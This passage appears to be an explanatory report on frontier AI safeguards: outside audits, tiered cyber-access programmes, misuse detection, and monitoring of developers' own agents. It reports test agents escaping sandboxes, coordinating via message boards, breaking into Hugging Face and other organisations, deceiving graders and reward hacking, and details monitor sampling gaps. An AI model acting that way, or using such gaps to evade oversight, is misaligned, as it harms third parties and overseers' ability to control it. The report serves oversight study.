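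Krell sells security services and had not seen METR's work, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his point. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. METR is also spreading its staff across its work inside Anthropic, an upcoming assessment of OpenAI's training run and tests of new models for both companies. If it misjudges something, there may be no other organisation with enough access to notice.

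### Two proposed standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for outside assessments, so that evaluators don't have to negotiate from scratch with each company. It covers the evaluator's independence from the developer, its access to what it needs, and its freedom to be open about its methods and limits. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, so readers can compare them with those of later assessments.

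METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks strong in all three areas, although Anthropic chose the evaluator and some information remains off limits. The July pilot gave evaluators good access but was weak on transparency because they could not disclose redactions. Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions, which is a clear improvement, but OpenAI has more control over their access than Anthropic has over METR's. Anthropic can block publication in the first of its tiers, which is hard to reconcile with an independent evaluation.

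*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels that describes how much confidence an audit can justify. The scale runs from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. An evaluator with complete freedom to publish could still provide little assurance if it had only a few weeks and had to trust the documents it was given.

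Apollo spent four months and Transluce six weeks on selected material, which puts their work near the bottom of this scale. METR's work inside Anthropic comes closer to continuous verification, because its staff can follow the company's work and hear from employees directly. None of these arrangements comes near AAL-4. METR said of its first review of Anthropic that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the process. Employee-like access makes deception harder, since more people would have to keep the secret, but METR still depends on Anthropic for the systems it searches and the records it reads.

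## Tiered access: who gets which model with which safeguards

When tests show that a model can break into computer systems, the developer must decide who may use that ability. A security engineer might ask the model to turn a flaw in her company's server into a working attack to see whether the flaw needs an urgent fix, but a thief could send an identical request. Biology has the same problem. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it pointed out that skill in designing the outer shells of viruses helps researchers deliver gene therapies but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish legitimate users from malicious ones, so the developer must help both or refuse both.

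Tiered access lets a developer check who the user is, loosen only the safeguards that get in the way of that person's work, or give defenders a model some months before everyone else. Many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, using automated identity checks, and later added more tiers. Anthropic began with a much smaller group.

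### Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself chose the first members of Project Glasswing. On 7 April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that companies including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia would use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software would also use it. They could search their own systems and open-source code for flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

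In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is sensible when places are scarce, though it favours organisations that are already large.

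The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software, and more than 33,000 of the total have so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because its survey covered only some partners. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the data came from 33 reports and that organisations classified their findings differently. The count also doesn't show how many of these flaws the partners would have found anyway. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

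### One model, two names

On 9 June, Anthropic released its first Fable and Mythos pair, which differ only in their safeguards. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, meaning attempts to train another model on Claude's answers. Glasswing members could use Claude Mythos 5, which didn't have the cyber classifiers. Anthropic also planned to do the reverse for selected biologists, removing the biology and chemistry classifiers but keeping the cyber ones. Users could therefore get help with the work Anthropic had approved without getting access to every dangerous ability.

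When Fable's classifiers flag a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers it instead, and the user is told. In June, that model was always Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cyber requests to Fable 5.2, released in November, still go to Opus 4.8, while biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.8 twice. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves.

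Anthropic's early data showed the fallback in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, but the rate varied widely between users. A web developer might never see it, while a biologist would have most questions in her field answered by Opus. Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. In early testing, it counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust.

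Anthropic launched Fable 5 with one hidden restriction, which lowered the model's performance on machine-learning research. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called this "shockingly hostile". Users who don't know about such a limit may mistake a degraded answer for the model's best work. Anthropic quickly reversed this, and Fable now refuses these requests or passes them to a weaker model, telling the user in either case.

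A more basic weakness of the pairing is that anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers has something close to Mythos. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a reward programme without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot prevent universal jailbreaks completely and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

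### Applying for access

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with an existing scheme that had loosened the filters on its Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current terms. The entry tier, Defense Access, covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software. For a hospital's security team to join, an administrator submits one application for the whole hospital, with its legal name, address and business registration number. The administrator shows a passport or other official photo identification, may have to take a live selfie, and uses an account with the hospital's email domain if it has one. The application also describes the team's work and confirms that the hospital uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its access keys at least every seven days.

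Anthropic aims to reply within two days. If it approves the hospital, an administrator generally assigns access to the staff who need it, and they may use it only on the hospital's own code, products and infrastructure. Paid security work on anyone else's systems needs separate approval. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier, and the biology safeguards stay on. Anthropic normally keeps records of members' use to look for abuse. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

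Red Team Access, for staff who attack systems with the owner's permission, requires more evidence. A testing firm can qualify if it has recently been credited with discovering a publicly catalogued flaw or if it holds a recognised accreditation. It must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls its employees' devices. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each new applicant with the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used.

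Anthropic tested the tiers by running Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten multistage attack exercises. The table combines the current terms with the October results reported by ETV Bharat and in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | User limit | Target review time | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
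| No approval | Code review, patching, sorting alerts | No application needed | None | None | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | Also investigating incidents, analysing malware, validating flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | Also authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer | 34 of 50 |
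| Specialized Access | Also tests of critical infrastructure | Organisations | 25 | None | 67.6% with no safeguards |

For users without approval, the classifiers stopped every attempt at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they intervened at some point in 46 of 50 attempts, but the other four succeeded, so a persistent attacker in this tier might eventually get through. Under Red Team Access, the model did as well as it did with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks a few extreme actions in this tier, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise relies on choosing members carefully and monitoring their use. The company said the results gave it confidence that it could safely share these abilities with more defenders. The results show that the filters separate the tiers, but the test could not measure whether the right people were in each tier.

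### Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, now has two tiers that need approval. OpenAI introduced them in August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). At launch, Daybreak Blue removed the outer filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red supplied models specially trained for security work, which refuse much less.

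In an internal test of the riskiest requests, including bypassing logins and chaining several flaws into one attack, ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests. With Blue access it completed 2.0%, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders, and these figures suggest that it is useful almost entirely for less aggressive work.

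OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more cautiously. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that a small group of organisations, which OpenAI declined to name, would use it first. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's safeguards. The staggered launch frustrated users, and Altman apologised and promised broader access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon.

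By the end of November, OpenAI was applying the following terms.

| Model | No Daybreak approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
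| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Blue approval therefore benefits defenders less as the models improve. A small security team that moves from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra gets a better model but loses its looser safeguards. Accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher risk get less than standard access, because OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of their risky cyber requests.

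Individuals can apply only for Blue and must be at least 18. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell access or pass it on to customers. A large contract does not guarantee approval. Under a participation agreement for Trusted Access for Cyber, a company's application answers become part of its contract with OpenAI, which gives OpenAI firmer grounds to act if the company lied.

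### Admitting the wrong people

An identity check can establish who someone is and where they work, but an approved employee might still misuse the access or lose control of the account. A stolen key like METR's would be far more useful to attackers if it gave access to a model with fewer safeguards.

Both companies have added controls against credential theft. OpenAI required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys from 1 September. Anthropic's seven-day limit on keys in Defense Access restricts how long a stolen key stays useful, and the company will stop accepting long-lived keys in that tier from 15 December. In Anthropic's higher tiers, an organisation that exceeds its user limit on the developer platform loses access in every workspace until it complies, which discourages members from sharing accounts. Some other protections depend on applicants telling the truth.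 For example, Anthropic asks Red Team applicants to attest that they run background checks.

Resale is harder to police because both companies also want security firms to serve customers. Anthropic lets an approved firm's staff use Claude for a client, provided the client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Only people Anthropic has vetted then control the model directly, though the firm must still check that the client owns the systems it wants tested.

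Vetting mistakes will matter more as the programmes grow. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need advanced cyber tools. Suppose 200,000 apply and 1 in 1,000 intends harm. If the checks catch 95% of the 200 attackers but wrongly reject 10% of the honest applicants, 10 attackers get in and almost 20,000 defenders stay out. These error rates are invented, but in any real programme stricter checks would admit fewer attackers and turn away more defenders.

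Individual cases show that the checks can be uneven. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a researcher reported passing the identity check but being unable to join. OpenAI's support staff reportedly had no way to escalate the case, although Anthropic had verified the same person instantly. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a smoother case in which Claude blocked a researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved them about three hours later. Two anecdotes cannot establish an error rate, and a published count of rejections and successful appeals would be much more useful.

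### Defenders left outside

AppSec Santa thought early applicants did best when they had public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published research or credited discoveries. An established security company can easily show such work, but a newcomer or the only technician at a small charity would find it hard. Anthropic offers smaller testing firms another route into Red Team Access, but they must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers.

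Access also varies by country. *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access worldwide, adds India and 14 other countries* (Arora, 2026) lists 14 countries reportedly included in Glasswing's June expansion. Apart from India, almost all are wealthy, and none is in Africa or Latin America. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. These security concerns are reasonable, but they could exclude an honest hospital or bank because of its country's government.

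Even approved foreign users depend on US government decisions for access. After the June launch, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because of a US export-control directive, then later restored them.

Admission also has commercial value. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In SecurityBrief US, the product chief of the security company ArmorCode promoted the company's verified access to Claude as a benefit to customers. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that OpenAI's partners, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco, can use its cyber models to protect their own clients. A competitor waiting for approval may lose business even if its engineers are just as good. Outsiders cannot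 fully check the selection for favouritism, because Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026).

The research firm Forrester, in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, argued that Mythos had widened the divide between "haves and have-nots" because it required both approval and a lot of money. The cost is a barrier, but it applies equally to Fable, which Anthropic sells at the same price. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* gives the current price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

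The developers reply that they are widening access as fast as they safely can. Anthropic says its public models can still review code, find flaws in a user's own software and help patch known problems. Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a code-scanning product, without joining the verification programme. This arrangement restricts how the model is used as well as who uses it, so it could reach many more defenders than individual vetting can, though only those with an Enterprise account.

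Both companies also subsidise some defenders. Anthropic offered up to $15 million in credits to US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with awards of up to $100,000 for smaller governments, according to Hoodline's *Claude Cash Blitz* (2026). It committed another $35 million in credits to open-source security, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. OpenAI helps run Patch the Planet, which more than 30 open-source projects, including Python, had joined by the time ITPro reported on it.

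The open-source work is the best answer to the complaint about poorer countries. When volunteers fix a flaw in Python, a ministry in Malawi can install the same update as a bank in New York. But the work doesn't help with software that the ministry commissioned for itself, and the government credits are only for the United States.

### A head start of a few months

Access control works only while attackers cannot get the same ability elsewhere. Nobody needs approval to use an open-weight model. AISI has estimated that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Anthropic forecast in June that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

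If AISI's estimate held for Mythos Preview, which Glasswing members received in early April 2026, open-weight models would have reached similar ability between early August and early November. Anthropic opened its three-tier programme on 6 October, near the end of that period. About 200 organisations would then have had most of the head start, while a defender approved in October might have had a month or less. A gap measured on past models may not hold for the next one, but even the longest estimate leaves little time for slow reviews. Distillation could shorten the gap further, which is why Anthropic restricts both cyberattacks and distillation attempts on Fable.

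OpenAI cites the same pressure as its reason for expanding Daybreak, describing a "narrowing window" for defenders to prepare. This supports giving defenders early access, but the benefit depends heavily on how quickly they can make repairs. Several months are enough to patch a web browser that updates itself, but may not be enough for a water company that can take the equipment running its pumps offline only once a year.

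## Monitoring customers and the company's own agents

Vetting establishes who an applicant is, but the developer still has to monitor what that person does with the model, and most users are never vetted. The developer therefore has to search a huge volume of ordinary conversations for a few harmful ones. It also has to monitor the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) that its own employees run, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack had ended.

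### From a request to a ban

Suppose a criminal asks a model for a program that will try a list of stolen passwords on a bank's login page. One classifier checks his request, and another checks the model's answer, because a request that looks innocent can still produce a dangerous answer. These classifiers check every exchange, so they have to be fast and inexpensive to run. They can pass doubtful cases to a slower, more capable model, as Anthropic's do on Opus 5.

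A criminal who splits the job into harmless-looking pieces may get past all of these checks, but the company can still catch him afterwards by reviewing the whole account. The review can reveal a pattern that no single conversation shows, such as 20 small programming questions that add up to a break-in. Anthropic's 2025 plan for its ASL-3 safeguards combined real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones that look for successful and attempted jailbreaks. The later checks matter most for the trusted users whom Anthropic exempts from blocking.

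Human investigators take over when the automated checks find something serious. OpenAI also accepts leads from employees, users, regulators and the press, and its incident plan sets out how to judge the severity of a case and whom to notify. Investigators may close the account, warn the victims or tell the authorities. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, that it disrupted every operation described there and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate".

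Investigators can see only what the company has kept. A real-time classifier needs only the text passing through it, but offline checks and account reviews need stored conversations. Those later checks cannot work if a customer's contract requires the company to delete everything immediately, or if the privacy terms bar staff from reading it. Stored conversations also let a company search for kinds of misuse it didn't know about when they took place. But keeping them exposes innocent customers' private or commercially sensitive conversations to the company's staff and to anyone who breaks into its servers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

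None of these layers protects an open-weight model running on a stranger's computer, because the developer never sees the conversations.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Harmful conversations are so rare that even an accurate filter mostly flags innocent ones. In an invented example, 100 of customers' 100 million conversations are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second check reads only the flagged conversations. Among those, it catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones.

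| Stage | Harmful conversations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 95 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Second check | About 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |

The last column follows from a general formula. If p is the share of conversations that are harmful, s the share of harmful ones the filter catches and f the share of innocent ones it wrongly flags, then:

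share of flags that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When p is one in a million, most flags are wrong unless f is tiny. The second check makes the work manageable. If an investigator needs 15 minutes for each flag, it cuts the work from about 25,000 hours to about 270. It also misses about five more harmful conversations, bringing the total missed to about 10 of the original 100.

The example is optimistic because it assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. The innocent conversations that reach the second check are the ones the first check rated most dangerous, such as a virologist's questions about her own research. If the second check wrongly flagged 20% of them rather than 1%, investigators would face about 20,000 false alarms.

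Reviewing whole accounts helps catch attackers who disguise their requests. Suppose a filter catches only 30% of an attacker's disguised conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. If the company investigates any account with at least three flags in 20 conversations, it will catch about 96% of such attackers and wrongly investigate about one innocent account in 900,000. The second figure assumes that false flags are spread randomly across innocent users, but a virologist who works on a sensitive subject every day will collect flags every day. Companies need exemptions for such users to avoid these false alarms, as well as for the users' convenience.

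Anthropic's published block rates for Fable include both correct blocks and false alarms. For Fable 5, Anthropic reported blocks in at most one session in 20. Attackers are unlikely to have been behind anywhere near that many sessions, so most of the blocks probably affected legitimate users, including scientists whose field Anthropic deliberately restricts.

Reward programmes measure the opposite error by paying people to get harmful requests past the filters. The search for a universal jailbreak before Fable 5's launch found none, and Anthropic succeeded in matching its reward participants. Neither result shows what share of real attackers succeed, because an attacker may need help with only one narrow question.

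A classifier also protects only the traffic it is run on. Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 it did not run them on conversations with its contractors, and it did not notice the gap during those eleven months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap affected about 133 million exchanges with some 50,000 people. Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report. According to a blog post on that report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

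### What Anthropic has caught

Anthropic labels each group it catches abusing AI with GTG, for Generative Threat Group, and a number. In November 2025, it described how a suspected state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, had used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, but AI agents did much of the work in between.

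One group, GTG-20006, ran espionage operations that Anthropic linked to the Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including government bodies and drone companies. Its agents tested its malicious software against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

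One criminal suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another collected more than 2,100 sets of tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. A daily review of suspicious accounts would have come too late to prevent the first break-in. Anthropic's monitoring ended these operations only after they had caused serious harm.

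The criminals also stole keys to AI services from their victims, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such theft weakens account-level checks because the account belongs to a genuine business with no history of misuse. The AI company has to notice a sudden change in how the account is used.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and only one case of misuse of any kind, an attempt at illicit distillation. That is mildly encouraging, but Fable had been public for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and only vetted users could get Mythos. Attackers may also have avoided the best-guarded models because Opus and Sonnet were good enough. Anthropic published its most notable cases rather than its most typical ones, and a company can describe only the misuse it has found. The number of published cases therefore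 doesn't measure what share of misuse the monitoring catches.

### Anthropic's checks on its own models

Inside the company, the person giving the instructions is usually trustworthy, but the model itself may take a harmful shortcut, hide what it has done or damage systems that its user never asked it to touch. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes three kinds of protection against this: a review before staff use a new model, monitoring of what agents have done, and measures that block an action immediately. Mowshowitz quotes much of the description in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

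Anthropic applied the early review to Model 2, an unreleased model that it calls "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". The company first allowed limited use in places with better controls. The review was short, consisted mostly of discussions among key staff, and relied mainly or entirely on evidence from older snapshots of the model. Mowshowitz welcomed the step but said the main review should perhaps come before wide internal use, which may pose the greatest danger. A longer review would delay Anthropic's own research, so the company has a strong incentive to keep it short.

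Most of the monitoring takes place after the agents have acted. Two older Claude models check records of what internal agents wrote and did for deception, sabotage, weakened security and attempts to avoid observation. The table shows how much they check for the internal users the system covers.

| Internal traffic | Share read | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning from the most common agent software | All | Claude Opus 4.6 |
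| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Prompts and responses from the most common coding agents, where an action might have a significant effect | 25% | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | Not given |
| All traffic, as an inconsistent extra | 0.02% | Not given |
| Some uses other than coding | None, though Anthropic logs most of it | None |

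Coverage is good for the most common agents but very thin in the category sampled at 0.2%. If an agent in that category repeated a harmful action ten times, there would be only about a 2% chance of any instance entering the sample. The agent would have to repeat it almost 350 times before the chance reached 50%.

The monitors raise far too many alarms for people to read, as expected from the base-rate example. A second stage cuts the false alarms by a factor of about 185, and researchers then read around 50 records a week. But in two cases the second stage also discarded most of the real problems. Mowshowitz thought this tolerable if the losses were random, since a model that often misbehaved would eventually be caught. If the losses follow a pattern, a whole type of misbehaviour could go unseen.

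Other measures act before any harm is done. Anthropic runs its most autonomous agents either in a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) or behind a classifier that can stop a risky command. Opus 4.8 also reviews proposed code changes, and the company guards its model weights separately. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic expects a model could get around the classifiers when it mattered. The Opus models doing the monitoring and code review are also less capable than Mythos 5 and Model 2, so subtle sabotage could be hard for them to recognise.

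### What the internal monitors miss

Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. A METR staff member who tested the monitoring found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. The monitoring skips steps in which the model uses no tools, on the assumption that they can't be dangerous. Mowshowitz objected that a model could use those steps to plan or to persuade its user, and recommended checking a small random sample of everything.

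ai.rud.is adds that the monitoring does not cover every employee or all use of the most sensitive computing clusters. Some internal agents ran unmonitored and deleted computing jobs. Anthropic aims eventually to have "eyes on everything", with complete logs of all critical AI development and AI systems to analyse them. It plans to get there by the time its models cross its threshold for automated research.

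The largest gap in monitoring was in the company's tests. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside suppliers. The company had watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran only automated reviews of a sample of the records afterwards. Those tests need the closest monitoring because testers switch off the cyber safeguards and encourage the model to keep trying.

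Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. The earliest break-in began in April, but Anthropic found them only when it began reviewing its records on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out in a letter that the review began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and argues that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Mowshowitz counts 141,006 test runs in which the models had internet access that Anthropic had not intended.

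Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a piece of malicious software would be a real attack if its environment was real, but then wrongly concluded that the environment was simulated. A monitor reading that reasoning live could have stopped the run.

Anthropic has since built such a monitor. When a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, a classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also extended offline monitoring to most other internal agents and added a modified classifier to some of its training environments. Monitoring during training carries an extra risk, because if a model earns more reward when the monitor misses its cheating, training can teach it to hide the cheating instead of stopping.

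Reading a model's reasoning has the same weakness. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. The company tries hard to avoid this because a model trained this way might learn to conceal its thinking. It rebuilt its training software to make such accidents less likely.

Human reviewers can also dismiss correct alerts. Anthropic found that its automated monitors had flagged some flawed training environments but human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

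### The Hugging Face incident

The most detailed public record of internal monitoring under pressure comes from OpenAI's failure in July. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be very persistent on ExploitGym, which measures whether models can find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off the cyber classifiers, as is usual when testing a model's full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared server that supplied software packages.

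They used that server to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. Some then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. OpenAI's technical report describes several moments when people could have stopped them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the package server; an OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and some forbidden internet access |
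| 27 June | A security tool reports a scan of the research network; staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to an administrator-level break-in on the package server, which they take offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests after adding restrictions |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
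| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security tool reports unusual activity on the company's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI identified the attacker. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later came from agent activity against OpenAI's internal systems. That activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and staff did not at first connect the two.

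OpenAI connected the alert to the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. While investigating the alert, it found Hugging Face login credentials in files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and had seen the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this exchange his favourite detail. If the agents had not carried on attacking OpenAI's systems after leaving Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its part.

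Only very fast detection could have limited the damage. Once the agents could run code in one part of Hugging Face's systems, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. By the end they had downloaded four private code repositories. With a monitor that sampled records the following day, Hugging Face could have learned who was attacking it, but the monitor would not have stopped the agents from getting in.

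The earlier alerts gave OpenAI much more time. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. On 27 June, 14 days before the break-in began, the staff on call knew that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff repaired the flaws they had found. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, so OpenAI restarted the tests with agents that tried just as hard to get out and found another route within about a day.

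OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also had records that showed the problem growing, but had not analysed them in time. After the incident, it used AI to search the models' reasoning in millions of past training and test runs. It found that cheating had become more common during the training runs behind the research model, and that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had also increased in at least one of those runs. In their reasoning, the models often openly stated their plans to deceive the automated graders.

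OpenAI argues that its customer safeguards would have caught the attack. When it ran the reviewing model from its coding product on records from the incident, the model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. In another experiment, the product's standard instructions and software reduced the agents' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, and the agents in the incident had not been trying to get past that reviewer. Still, the results suggest that the company left out a useful protection. Unlike a filter that blocks all hacking, a monitor that stops only attacks on systems outside the test would not ruin a hacking test.

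Outsiders cannot fully check OpenAI's account of the three missed alerts. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but none of the alerts.

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all work with the research model five days later, before wider pauses in training. It also promised tighter network controls, more monitoring of models' reasoning and a more centralised response to incidents. The centralised response may matter most, because the alerts of 27 June and 5 July were both investigated, but investigators let the test continue after the first and restart after the second.

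## Who can stop a release

On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced a suspicious network scan to their own cyber test and advised that the test could continue. A company can detect a problem and still go ahead, so it matters who hears about a worrying result and what that person can do about it. Others can ignore an adviser who recommends a delay, but someone with a veto can stop a release even if everyone else wants to proceed. At most developers, safety staff advise and executives who also run the business decide.

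The table shows how five companies move from assessment to decision. The entries for Google DeepMind and Amazon are based on the frameworks they published in February 2025.

| Developer | Writes the assessment | Reviews it | Decides | Can overrule | Is told afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or someone he designates | Board, including its Safety and Security Committee | Board committee; the public, through a system card |
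| Anthropic | Specialist staff | Colleagues, who comment on it | Responsible Scaling Officer, jointly with the chief executive under the 2025 policy | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, for some risk reports | Board and Trust; the public, through system cards and risk reports |
| Google DeepMind | Safety researchers | One or more internal councils | Whichever council is appropriate | Unclear | The public; governments, if a serious risk remains |
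| Meta | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Board has general oversight | The public, through a preparedness report |
| Amazon | Evaluation team | Head of the model team, chief security officer and lawyers | Senior leadership | None named | The public, at launch |

### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

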